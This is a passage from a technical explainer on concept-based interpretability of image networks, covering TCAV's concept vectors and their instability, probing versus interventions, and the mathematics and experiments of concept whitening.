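The average similarity over all 32 concepts was only about 0.08, although the vectors detected their concepts well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets caused the low similarity. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of the pictures in Pascal but 0.5% of those in ADE20K.

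Two vectors can both detect a concept correctly and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose two axes always have the same value, 1 for pictures with stripes and 0 for others. A classifier that uses only the first axis has the vector (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has (0, 1). Both detect stripes perfectly, yet their cosine similarity is 0. TCAV can also give opposite results for them. If the zebra score is twice the first axis's value minus the second's, the sensitivity is 2 along the first vector and −1 along the second, so the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. When stripes appear in a real picture, both axes rise from 0 to 1 and the zebra score goes up by 1.

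Ramaswamy and colleagues also question the assumption that a network recognises simple concepts first and builds classes from them. Their explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen-door", but all five were harder for linear classifiers to learn than "bathroom". The network is therefore unlikely to depend on detecting bathtubs, for example, to recognise a bathroom.

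Even with the concept pictures fixed, the choice of random pictures causes variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Results from experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models were consistent with this.

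In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. They attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero, because the slightest change in the vector can reverse its sign. If 60% of zebra pictures have a clearly positive sensitivity, 20% a clearly negative one and 20% almost none, the score can fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 however precise the vector is. They recommend averaging the scores of several runs, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. *α-TCAV* (2026) also warns that a stable vector need not give a stable score. Neither averaging runs nor adding random pictures helps if the concept pictures are biased, since more random pictures only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong direction.

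### Information that is present and information that is used

Training a classifier to predict a concept from a layer's values is called probing. A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but the later layers may not use it.

TCAV goes beyond probing because the derivative depends on the later layers. But it measures the effect of a tiny step along the probe's vector, and the example with two identical axes shows that such a step may not resemble any change that real stripes cause. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore uses two directions for each concept. The decoding direction is used to detect the concept, and the encoding direction is used to find how the answer changes as the concept's presence varies. In the example, (1, 0) is a good decoding direction, but stripes move the layer's values along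 (1, 1). Subtracting the average values for pictures without stripes from the average for pictures with them gives (1, 1). Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this difference of averages because it gives the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing.

A larger intervention provides more direct evidence of an effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes how changing the values of chosen units in an image generator can alter the trees or doors in its pictures. The result is easy to check because anyone can see what else in the picture has changed, whereas an image classifier returns only scores.

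Researchers have since applied the idea to vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text. *Line of Sight* (2025) warns that linear probes often find features with no causal role in such a model. To test whether a feature had a causal role, the researchers averaged a layer's values over pictures of each of two classes, added the difference between the averages to the values for a picture of the first class, and checked whether the model's caption then described the second class.

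*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test with colours. The researchers made vectors for six colours, in one method by averaging the model's values over artificial pictures of a single coloured shape in different positions. When they gave the model Qwen a photograph of a red rose, subtracted the "red" vector and added the "blue" one, Qwen described the rose as blue. Each vector came from a single shade but worked on photographs with varied shades and lighting, so it apparently captured more than that shade.

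Such an experiment shows that a direction can change the answer in the way its name predicts, which no probe can show. It does not show whether the model relies on that direction when no vector is added, because the added vector may produce values that no real photograph would. It also only partly tests purity. Qwen still described a rose, so the vectors had not erased the flower, but they could have changed other properties that the description did not mention.

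## How concept whitening works

Kim and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and looked for a direction that fitted each concept. Chen and colleagues doubted that an ordinary latent space has suitable directions, because nothing in training gives it the right shape. Concept whitening (CW) therefore reshapes the space during training by replacing one layer's normalisation step with a whitening step and a rotation.

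### The geometric objection to concept vectors

When all of a layer's values lie far from the origin, the point where every axis is zero, arrows drawn from the origin to pictures of different concepts can point in almost the same direction. Suppose pictures of horses are centred on (10, 11) and pictures of boats on (11, 10). The arrows to these two centres have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so horses and boats appear to be the same concept. Subtracting the average of all pictures solves this. If that average is (10.5, 10.5), the arrows become (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in opposite directions.

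A centred space can still be elongated. The covariance matrix Σ describes its shape, with the variance of each axis on the diagonal and the covariances between axes elsewhere. In the example used from here on,

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

The values on both axes have a variance of 5, but they rise and fall together, so the pictures form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. If horses are centred on (2, 1) and boats on (1, 2), the arrows from the origin to those centres have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Most of each arrow runs along the diagonal, where all pictures vary a lot, and only the small part at right angles to it separates horses from boats.

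The first half of the objection does not apply to TCAV's vectors. A linear classifier computes w · z + b. If every point shifts by the same vector c, the same weights w still separate the groups once the intercept b changes to b − w · c. The concept vector, which is at right angles to the classifier's boundary, therefore does not depend on where the origin is. The origin does matter when Kim and colleagues rank pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's layer values and a concept vector.

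Elongation is a more serious problem, although a classifier avoids part of it too. The linear discriminant, a standard classifier, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(m − μ), where m is the average for pictures with the concept and μ is the average for all pictures. In the example, this gives (0.667, −0.333) for horses and (−0.333, 0.667) for boats. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so the vectors do not point the same way. But horses raise both of the layer's values, while a step along the horse vector raises the first and lowers the second. The step that TCAV tests therefore differs from the change that the concept causes, as it did with the two identical stripe axes.

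Whitening makes Σ the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula reduces to m − μ. The direction that detects a concept is then the same as the direction in which the concept moves the average. This is arguably a better reason for whitening than the claim that unrelated concepts point the same way without it.

The two teams also disagree about the angles between concept vectors. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular. They considered this natural, and used it to make finer comparisons by training a classifier to separate one concept from the other. Chen and colleagues want the vectors for pictures of different concepts to be nearly perpendicular, which suits unrelated concepts such as horses and boats better than related ones such as two hair colors.

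### What batch normalisation leaves undone

Many convolutional networks already contain a layer that centres and rescales their values. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. A network trains on mini-batches, small groups of pictures drawn at random, and for each mini-batch the layer replaces every value z by

γ · (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The layer computes each axis's mean and variance from the mini-batch. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β, which let it restore the original scale if that works better. With batch normalization, one image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. After training, the layer uses fixed averages, so its output for a picture does not depend on the other pictures in the mini-batch.

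Batch normalisation centres the data on the origin but does not remove the elongation. In the example it divides both values by √5, which leaves a correlation of 0.8. Ioffe and Szegedy considered removing correlations as well, but judged that this would take too much computation. They also pointed out that a mini-batch may contain fewer examples than the layer has axes, in which case the covariance matrix has no inverse.

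### Whitening from the covariance matrix

Whitening finishes the job. Put the centred values of n pictures into the columns of a table Z, so that Σ = ZZᵀ / n. Multiplying every column by a matrix W changes the covariance matrix to WΣWᵀ, and the aim is

WΣWᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides on the right by W gives WΣWᵀW = W, and cancelling W and then Σ leaves

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

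Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare several solutions, since infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. CW uses the one known as ZCA whitening. It starts from the decomposition Σ = DΛDᵀ, in which the columns of D are perpendicular directions along the length and breadth of the cloud and Λ holds the variance along each. The whitening matrix is then

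W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ

Reading from right to left, the program turns the cloud so that its long and short directions lie on the axes, divides each value by its standard deviation, and turns the cloud back. The example has a variance of 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the program divides by 3 and by 1, and the whole operation is

W = [[0.667, −0.333], [−0.333, 0.667]]

The new first value is (2z₁ − z₂) / 3. Its variance is (4 × 5 − 4 × 4 + 5) / 9 = 1, and its covariance with the new second value is zero. Horses move from (2, 1) to (1, 0) and boats from (1, 2) to (0, 1), so their arrows are now at right angles.

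Whitening does not always separate the concepts, although Chen and colleagues list separating them as one of its purposes in slides on the method. It guarantees only that the axes are uncorrelated over all the pictures together. If horses had been centred on (1, 0) and boats on (0, 1), whitening would have changed the cosine similarity between the two centres from 0 to −0.8.

### Why the rotation is free

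Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Qᵀ after whitening gives the covariance matrix

(QᵀW) Σ (QᵀW)ᵀ = Qᵀ (WΣWᵀ) Q = QᵀQ = I

The data stay white whichever orthogonal matrix Q is used. White data have the same spread in every direction, so their spread gives no reason to prefer one set of perpendicular axes to another. CW uses this freedom to choose axes that match concepts.

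The choice of W matters a great deal during training, even though a rotation follows. In *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) first tried PCA whitening, which leaves out the final turn and so puts the longest direction of the cloud on axis 1, the next longest on axis 2, and so on. If two directions are about equally long, their order varies randomly between mini-batches, and the axes keep changing places. On handwritten digits, a four-layer network trained this way did little better than guessing, whereas ZCA whitening made training faster than no whitening. ZCA whitening avoids the swaps by returning to the original axes, and Kessy and colleagues prove that it changes the values less than any other whitening, measured by average squared distance. CW needs this stability because it keeps the same Q for many mini-batches, and if the whitened axes changed places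 in between, a "horse" axis would point at something else.

Decomposing a matrix for every mini-batch is slow on graphics processors. Chen and colleagues therefore adapt a method from *Iterative Normalization* (2019), which approximates W by Newton's method, using only matrix multiplications. Let t be the sum of the variances in Σ and let S = Σ / t. The program starts with P₀ = I and repeats

Pₖ = ½ (3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³ S)

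After the last step, the algorithm divides the result by √t. In the example, t is 10, and five steps give entries of 0.665 and −0.332, compared with exact values of 0.667 and −0.333. Directions with little variance need more steps. After five steps, a direction with 0.01% of the total variance has a standard deviation of about 0.08 instead of 1, so the data are only approximately white.

### The objective that aims the axes

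To name k axes, a user supplies k sets of pictures, one for each concept. Let mⱼ be the average whitened vector of the pictures for concept j, and let qⱼ be column j of Q. The value of a picture on axis j is the product of qⱼ with its whitened vector, so the average value of concept j on its own axis is qⱼ · mⱼ. CW looks for the orthogonal matrix that maximises the total

q₁ · m₁ + q₂ · m₂ + … + qₖ · mₖ

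Suppose two concepts have the averages m₁ = (1, 1) and m₂ = (−1, 1) after whitening. With the original axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Turning both axes by an angle θ gives

2 (cos θ + sin θ)

which is largest at 45 degrees. The axes are then (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), each pointing straight at its concept, and the total is 2.83.

Chen and colleagues also want pictures without a concept to score low on its axis, but the formula has no term for those pictures. Whitening partly makes up for this by making every axis average zero over the main data. If horses score well above zero on their axis, the other pictures must average below zero. Some of those pictures, such as donkeys, could still score as high as horses.

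### An exact solution, and why training does not use it

If the rest of the network stays fixed and each score is a plain average, this problem has an exact solution. Put the vectors m₁ to mₖ in the columns of a matrix M. The total is then the trace of QᵀM, the sum of its diagonal entries. Finding the orthogonal matrix that maximises such a trace is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1964. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, a 2015 survey, gives the solution for square matrices: decompose M into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal, and set

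Q = UVᵀ

The maximum is the sum of the numbers in S. In the example both numbers are √2, so the maximum is again 2.83. A layer usually has far more axes than there are concepts. *Non-Gradient Manifold Neural Network* (2021) gives the corresponding formula for that case. The formula fixes the k named axes, and any perpendicular directions can fill the remaining columns.

The solution may include a mirror reflection. Bernal and Lawrence (2019), in *Characterization and Computation of Matrices of Maximal Trace over Rotations*, discuss the version that allows only rotations without reflection. For CW, this restriction does not matter as long as one axis has no name, because reversing that axis undoes the reflection without changing the total. The same mathematics appears in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026), where the aim is to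 bring whitened values as close as possible to a set of target values. Rotation does not change lengths, so minimising the squared distance is the same as maximising a trace.

Chen and colleagues justify a gradual method by noting that problems with a linear objective and quadratic constraints are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly. This particular problem is easy when the features are fixed and the scores are averages, but their training meets neither condition. Every mini-batch changes the earlier layers, and therefore M. The scores also take maxima over regions of the picture, as described below, so their total is no longer a trace.

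Even with plain averages, solving the problem afresh at each update would be risky. The formula leaves the unnamed axes undetermined, so they could change completely from one update to the next, and the later layers have learned weights for particular axes. Axis swapping ruined training with PCA whitening in a similar way. Rotating the axes only slightly at each update gives the later layers time to adjust.

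### Small steps that keep the axes perpendicular

Ordinary gradient descent would subtract a multiple of the gradient G from Q. G measures how the loss, here the negative of the total, changes with each entry of Q. In the example, a step of 0.1 from the original axes would give the columns (1.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1.1). Each has length 1.10 instead of 1, so the output would no longer be white.

CW uses the Cayley transform instead. It first computes

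A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. The update is

Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q

where η sets the size of the step. To check that Q_new is orthogonal, write B for ηA/2 and C for (I + B)⁻¹(I − B). Because Bᵀ = −B, the transpose of C is (I + B)(I − B)⁻¹. These factors can change places freely, so CᵀC = I. Multiplying by C therefore only turns the axes.

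In the example, G has the columns (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so A = [[0, 2], [−2, 0]]. A step of η = 0.1 turns the axes by 11.4 degrees and raises the total from 2 to 2.36. With η = 0.414, the axes reach the best position in one step. With η = 1, they turn by 90 degrees and the total is 2 again.

Chen and colleagues found that a fixed step size did not work well, so they use a curvilinear search, which tries different step sizes along the curve that the formula traces. The search comes from *A Feasible Method for Optimization with Orthogonality Constraints* (Wen and Yin, 2010) and was designed to need less computation per step than methods that project back onto the set of orthogonal matrices. The updates stop when A = 0, which happens at the best position but also at others. In the example, A is zero after a turn of 225 degrees, where both axes point directly away from their concepts. Small random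 differences between batches help the program move away from such positions.

The inverse in the formula is the expensive part. Li, Li and Todorovic (2020), in *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform*, replace it with a short loop of matrix multiplications,

Y ← Q − (η/2) A (Q + Y)

written here in CW's notation. Their algorithms run the loop twice per update. CW keeps the inverse but updates Q only once every 20 batches. Each update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and Chen and colleagues noticed no significant slowdown.

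### Positions, pictures and pooled scores

In a convolutional layer, CW treats every position of the feature maps as a separate example. A batch of n pictures with maps of h × w positions therefore gives a table with d rows, one per channel, and h × w × n columns. Having this many columns eases Ioffe and Szegedy's worry about small batches. In a layer with 512 channels and 7 × 7 maps, 64 pictures provide 3,136 columns, though neighbouring positions are often alike. The program whitens and rotates the columns, then arranges them back into maps. The map for the "horse" channel should then show where in the picture the horse is.

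CW scores a whole picture by averaging the largest value from each small block of the map, the compromise described earlier. The score is close to a plain average in early layers, where maps are large, and depends more on the maximum in late layers, where maps are small. The gradient for a concept's axis is the negative average of the whitened vectors at the positions that supplied the maxima.

Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated across positions, but when each picture is given a single score per axis, those scores can still be correlated. Suppose half the pictures are bedrooms, each with a bed in one of four positions and a lamp in another, and the rest show neither. Across positions, "bed" and "lamp" have a correlation of only −0.14, because they never occupy the same position. Across pictures, their scores have a correlation of 1, and whitening the positions leaves it at 1.

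### The training loop

Training uses two collections of pictures. The main collection has labels for the task, such as types of scene, and needs no concept labels. The concept pictures need no task labels. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues cropped labelled objects, such as aeroplanes and beds, from the MS COCO photo collection and used them as concept pictures for networks that recognised scenes. The procedure is:

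1. Take a network already trained with batch normalisation and replace one of its batch-normalisation layers with a CW layer. Start with any orthogonal Q, such as the identity matrix.
2. Run a mini-batch from the main collection. Compute μ and W from it, and pass QᵀW(z − μ) to the next layer. Adjust the weights of the other layers to reduce the classification error, but keep Q fixed.
3. Add μ and W to running averages, which replace them when the trained network is in use.
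4. After every 20 of these mini-batches, run one batch of pictures for each concept. Compute the gradient for each named axis and set the columns of G for all other axes to zero.
5. Smooth G by averaging it with its earlier values, G′ ← βG′ + (1 − β)G, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the earlier values count. Find a step size by curvilinear search and update Q with the Cayley transform, using G′ in place of G. Keep all other weights fixed.

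In step 2, the program must account for the fact that μ and W depend on the weights it is adjusting. Otherwise, as Ioffe and Szegedy describe, the program keeps raising a constant to reduce the error, but the normalisation subtracts it each time, so the constant grows without limit while the error stays the same.

If the network is already trained, one more epoch (one pass through the main collection) is usually enough, and accuracy hardly changes. Some retraining is necessary because the later layers were trained for the old axes and CW, unlike the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, does not apply a reverse rotation. The network's non-linear function also typically comes directly after the normalisation layer, so it now acts on different combinations of the old values.

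The concept pictures affect only Q. The layers below never receive an error signal from them, so CW looks for the direction in which the wheel pictures differ most from the average of the main collection, rather than training the network to recognise wheels. If all the wheels in those pictures are metal, the "wheel" axis may measure metal instead, as Farhadi and colleagues' classifier did. In an early layer that responds only to colours and simple textures, a "horse" axis will measure the colours and textures typical of horse pictures.

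### The limit for correlated concepts

Uncorrelated axes cannot fully match concepts that are themselves correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are perfect scores for two concepts, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Kessy and colleagues show that the correlations between whitened and original variables always form a matrix QP^(1/2), where P = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]] holds the original correlations and Q is orthogonal. They prove that the total correlation of the new variables with their own originals is largest when Q = I. P has the variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ along its two diagonals, so its square root gives

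own concept: ( √(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ) ) / 2

other concept: ( √(1 + ρ) − √(1 − ρ) ) / 2

| Correlation between the concepts | Axis with its own concept | Axis with the other concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, each axis in the best symmetric pair still has a correlation of 0.45 with the other axis's concept. One axis can match its concept perfectly, but the other can then reach a correlation of only 0.6 with its own. Extra axes in the layer do not help, because these two must still be uncorrelated.

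CW maximises average scores, which are closely related to correlations. If a share p of the main pictures show a concept, and its concept pictures are typical of them, then under plain averaging

qⱼ · mⱼ = r · √( (1 − p) / p )

where r is the correlation between axis j and the presence of the concept. For equally common concepts, maximising the total is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the correlations. Otherwise the rarer concept counts for more, with a factor of about 10 if 1% of pictures show it and 1 if half do.

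Such differences can produce a badly misnamed axis. Suppose an early layer responds only to the blue in pictures of aeroplanes and sky, with whitened averages of (4, 0) for aeroplanes and (1, 0) for sky. The best total is 4.12, with "aeroplane" on the axis (0.970, 0.243) and "sky" on (0.243, −0.970). Even at this optimum, aeroplane pictures average 0.97 on the "sky" axis, four times the 0.24 average for sky pictures.

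Because CW whitens over positions, the limit depends on how strongly concepts correlate at the same position. It is severe for properties of the same object, such as "wheel" and "metal", and milder for objects that appear side by side. In deep layers, each position depends on a large part of the picture, so neighbouring objects can become correlated there too.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict, and use aeroplanes and sky as their example. They suggest sorting concepts into general topics and requiring only axes from different topics to be uncorrelated. With two topics of two concepts each, the covariance matrix could be

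```
1.0  0.8  0    0
0.8  1.0  0    0
0    0    1.0  0.8
0    0    0.8  1.0
```

Within each block, both axes could now match their concepts perfectly. But a high "aeroplane" value would also make a high "sky" value likely, as in real photographs. Someone would have to choose the topics, much as Jayaraman and colleagues sorted attributes into groups, and the axes for correlated concepts in different topics still could not both match perfectly. Chen and colleagues left this idea for future work, and later methods developed it.

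### Axes without a name

Most axes in a CW layer are not assigned a concept. With seven concepts and 512 channels, 505 axes remain unnamed. These axes rotate with the named ones because all the axes must stay perpendicular. Later layers can use the unnamed axes freely.

With plain averages, the exact solution gives each concept's pictures an average of zero on every unnamed axis, because the named axes span the vectors m₁ to mₖ. An unnamed axis can still carry information about a concept. For example, if white aeroplanes scored high on it and grey ones equally far below zero, extreme values in either direction would indicate an aeroplane, and a later layer could use them to help recognise one.

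The unnamed axes can also matter more than the named ones. Chen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether skin lesions were malignant, with one named axis for patients under 20 and another for lesions at least 10 mm across. The network depended most on an unnamed axis, number 76. In the pictures with the highest values on that axis, the regions that contributed most tended to lie along the lesion's border. Doctors treat an irregular border as a warning sign of melanoma. The researchers proposed adding a named axis for irregular borders in future work, but a doctor would first have to label the pictures.

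## What the concept whitening experiments measured

Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on scene-recognition networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 types of place. The concept pictures were the MS COCO crops, which cover 80 kinds of object. Some experiments test whether CW harms the network, and others test whether the named axes represent the concepts they are named after.

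### Accuracy on scenes

Chen and colleagues replaced one batch-normalisation layer in each of four standard networks with a CW layer, named three axes after randomly chosen concepts and trained for one more epoch. They repeated this five times with new concepts and averaged the results over the replaced layers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five choices.

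| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, with CW | Change (points) | Top-5, original | Top-5, with CW | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% | −0.3 | 84.2% | 83.8% | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% | −0.6 | 84.6% | 84.2% | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% | +0.2 | 85.1% | 85.2% | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% | +0.2 | 85.2% | 85.6% | +0.4 |

Accuracy varied with the layer where CW was applied, which the averages don't show. ResNet18 reached 54.0% with CW in layer 4 but 53.5% with CW in layer 16, one point below the original. The named axes detect their concepts best in layer 16, so in this network the most useful position for CW also lowers accuracy the most. ResNet50 reached 55.3% with CW in some early layers and 54.6% with CW in the last layer tested. With CW in those early layers it was more accurate than the original, possibly because of the additional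 epoch, which the original networks apparently did not get. Raising the number of named concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point.

These results show that networks lose little accuracy with CW, but they do not measure detection, purity or use. The network can use the unnamed axes freely, so accuracy could stay high even if all three names were wrong.

### Angles between concepts

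Chen and colleagues had argued that in an ordinary latent space, arrows from the origin to pictures of unrelated concepts point in similar directions. To measure this, they named seven axes in layer 16 of ResNet18. Let d(p, q) be the average cosine similarity between a picture of concept p and a picture of concept q, and d(p, p) the average between two pictures of p. They calculated the ratio

d(p, q) / √( d(p, p) · d(q, q) )

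which is 1 when pictures of the two concepts are as alike as pictures of the same one. For comparison they used a standard network and a network without whitening that they had trained with an additional loss, which penalised its first few axes for failing to tell the concepts apart.

| Network | Average ratio | Average similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Standard with concept loss | 0.85 | 0.74 |
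| CW | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two concepts' average arrows, with every arrow scaled to length 1 before averaging. The three values correspond to angles of about 20, 32 and 70 degrees.

Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of the similarity within a concept, about 0.79 in the standard network and 0.14 with CW. The vectors for two pictures of horses therefore also became much less similar. In a whitened space with 512 dimensions, the vectors for almost any two pictures are nearly perpendicular, so whitening alone would explain most of the drop to 0.05.

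The experiment supports the geometric objection to ordinary latent spaces, but it cannot test whether each axis represents the concept it is named after. Rotation doesn't change angles, so apart from any effect of pooling, the results would be the same if CW had aligned every axis with the wrong concept. Chen and colleagues conclude from the middle row that whitening is crucial for pure concepts. But if all pictures shared a large component on the unnamed axes, the arrows would be similar however well the named axes worked.

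"Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" also plots the correlations between axes on test pictures. With CW, these were close to zero in every layer shown, while many pairs of axes in the standard network were strongly correlated. This confirms that the whitening carries over to new pictures, which matters for purity, although uncorrelated axes can still share information.

### Detecting concepts in held-out crops

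The most direct evidence on whether an axis matches its name is an AUC that Chen and colleagues call purity. They chose 14 COCO concepts at random, trained CW on them in two groups of seven, and measured how well each axis separated new crops of its own concept from crops of the other 79. They compared CW with TCAV's vectors, directions from interpretable basis decomposition, and the best single filter of a standard network. CW scored highest in most comparisons across eight layers.

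The exact AUCs that Chen and colleagues print are for three concepts, with four ways of reducing a feature map to one value:

| Value used | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 2 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
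| Average of positive values | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
| Average of block maxima (chosen) | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

In layer 16, an aeroplane crop scored higher on the "aeroplane" axis than a crop of something else 99.3% of the time, which is strong evidence that the axis detects aeroplanes. Chen and colleagues also covered small patches of some high-scoring pictures to find which patches affected the score. The "horse" axis depended on legs in layer 12 and on the body in layer 16. In a picture with both a book and a person, the axis for each concept responded to the region that showed it.

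The test pictures are crops of objects, but the network classifies whole scenes. The Places365 pictures that scored highest on the "bench" axis showed slats and wood textures, and those that scored highest on the "umbrella" axis showed tents. Chen and colleagues explain that an axis can respond to similar things when the main collection has no pictures of the concept. That response is reasonable, but a user who sees a high "bench" value for a scene would still be misled.

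Even on crops, a high AUC leaves room for a serious confusion. Suppose an "airplane" axis ranks aeroplanes above 78 of the other concepts without error but cannot tell them from kites at all. If every concept has the same number of test pictures, its AUC is

(78 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 79 = 0.994

which is slightly higher than the AUC that Chen and colleagues measured.

Concept directions with a higher AUC can be less pure. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) compared two kinds of concept direction in a modern image-text model. Directions based on the average picture of each concept had an AUC of 0.907, but they can also pick up whatever else tends to appear with the concept. Directions that controlled for the other labelled concepts had an AUC of 0.868 and overlapped much less with each other.

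The AUC also doesn't measure how much information the other axes contain about the concept. Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The 'Black Box'* (2020), the university's announcement of CW, describes "only one neuron" as controlling the information about one concept at a time. To support that claim, a researcher would have to try to detect aeroplanes from the other 511 axes and fail. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier work on single units, noting that a unit might detect a concept without containing all the network's information about it. In *CBM-Bench* (2026), purity is the gap in agreement with a concept between the best-matching axis and the second best, so a second "airplane" axis would lower the purity score but leave the first axis's AUC unchanged.

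Some of CW's lead over other methods may come from how Chen and colleagues set up the comparison. For TCAV and basis decomposition, they trained each classifier to separate crops of one concept from random pictures in the main collection. Such a classifier can partly succeed by telling close-up crops from whole scenes, but this doesn't help when all the test pictures are crops. The seven CW axes have to be perpendicular, so they cannot all point in the direction that separates crops from scenes. The comparison also leaves out the network with the concept loss, which had been trained to detect concepts on particular axes and would have been the closest competitor.

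### What the early "airplane" axis responds to

With CW in layer 2, the pictures with the highest "airplane" values generally show a white or grey object on a blue background. Pictures with high "bed" values tend to have warm colours, and those with high "person" values tend to have dark backgrounds and vertical streaks of light.

Chen and colleagues regard this as a discovery. They interpret a pale object on blue as a primitive characteristic that the network uses to approximate an aeroplane, and they suggest that researchers could define such primitives formally and build on them. On this view, "airplane" is the target for CW, and the top pictures show how close the layer came to it.

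The axis could equally be called misnamed. Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a blue bed that ranks higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers. The AUC of 0.818 means that colour picks out aeroplane crops fairly well, but a bed crop scores below a crop of something else about three times in ten.

Both readings fit the same behaviour, and the name does little harm as long as nobody treats a high value as a sign of an aeroplane. But the claim that the network uses this primitive needs more evidence. What an axis responds to depends partly on how the researchers reduce the feature map to one value. With the maximum, the top "bed" pictures seem to share boundaries between colours instead of warm colours, and with the average, the top "person" pictures share a dense texture. CW also fits the direction to the concept pictures regardless of how later layers use it, and Chen and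 colleagues measured the importance of scene concepts only in layer 16.

Chen and colleagues also followed single pictures as they moved the CW layer deeper. A photograph of a sunset ranks high on "bed" and low on "airplane" at first, but in later layers its "airplane" rank rises and its "bed" rank falls. They suggest that the network may use skies to detect aeroplanes. If so, even the deep "airplane" axis partly measures sky. Zhou and Gerych argue that a CW "airplane" axis also captures sky, because CW fits the axis to the average of its example pictures, but they did not test this on a CW network.

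Each point on these paths comes from a separately trained network with CW in a different layer. Duke Today instead describes an image travelling through successive layers while the network's representation becomes more sophisticated. The paths show percentile ranks, which Chen and colleagues used because most pictures have values near zero on both axes. A large change in rank can therefore reflect a small change in value.

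### Shuffling one axis to measure its importance

To test whether the network used the named axes in layer 16, Chen and colleagues calculated the shuffling ratio described earlier, which they call concept importance, for each axis. The losses in the ratio can cover all classes or only the network's probability for one class. The one-class loss weights pictures with and without that class equally. The "airplane" axis mattered for recognizing airfields, and the "book" axis for recognizing libraries.

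Whitening makes this score more informative than in an ordinary layer. If two axes carry nearly the same values, a network can use both, and shuffling either one may have little effect on its performance. CW rules out such near-copies because its axes are uncorrelated, though they may still depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

A high score does not confirm that an axis measures the concept it is named for, since an "airplane" axis that actually measured open sky would also matter for airfields. Shuffling does not show whether a higher value makes "airfield" more or less likely. It can also create combinations that would not occur in a photograph, such as a bedroom with the "airplane" value of a runway, and the network's errors on these may not reflect how it handles real pictures. Because the score is a ratio, it also depends on the network's loss before shuffling. A loss that rises from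 0.10 to 0.15 gives a score of 1.5, while the same increase from 1.00 gives 1.05.

Chen and colleagues report no interventions on the concept values. One could, for example, raise the "airplane" value for an image of an empty field and check whether "airfield" became more likely while labels that depend only on sky did not.

### Skin lesions

Chen and colleagues used 9,058 close-up photographs from the ISIC archive to study malignant skin lesions, training on 80% and testing on the rest. Because the two classes differ in size, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions. It was 71.65% for a standard ResNet18 and 72.26% with CW, averaged over the layers they replaced. They suggest that whitening may have helped training, but with about 1,800 test pictures, a difference of 0.6 points could be chance.

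The experiment used age and size as its two named concepts because the archive records both. CW had a higher AUC than the other methods for age, while all methods were about equal for size. A patient's age is not directly visible in a photograph of a lesion, so the age axis must measure some visible feature that correlates with youth, just as a detector for an animal's diet must rely on features of the animal's appearance.

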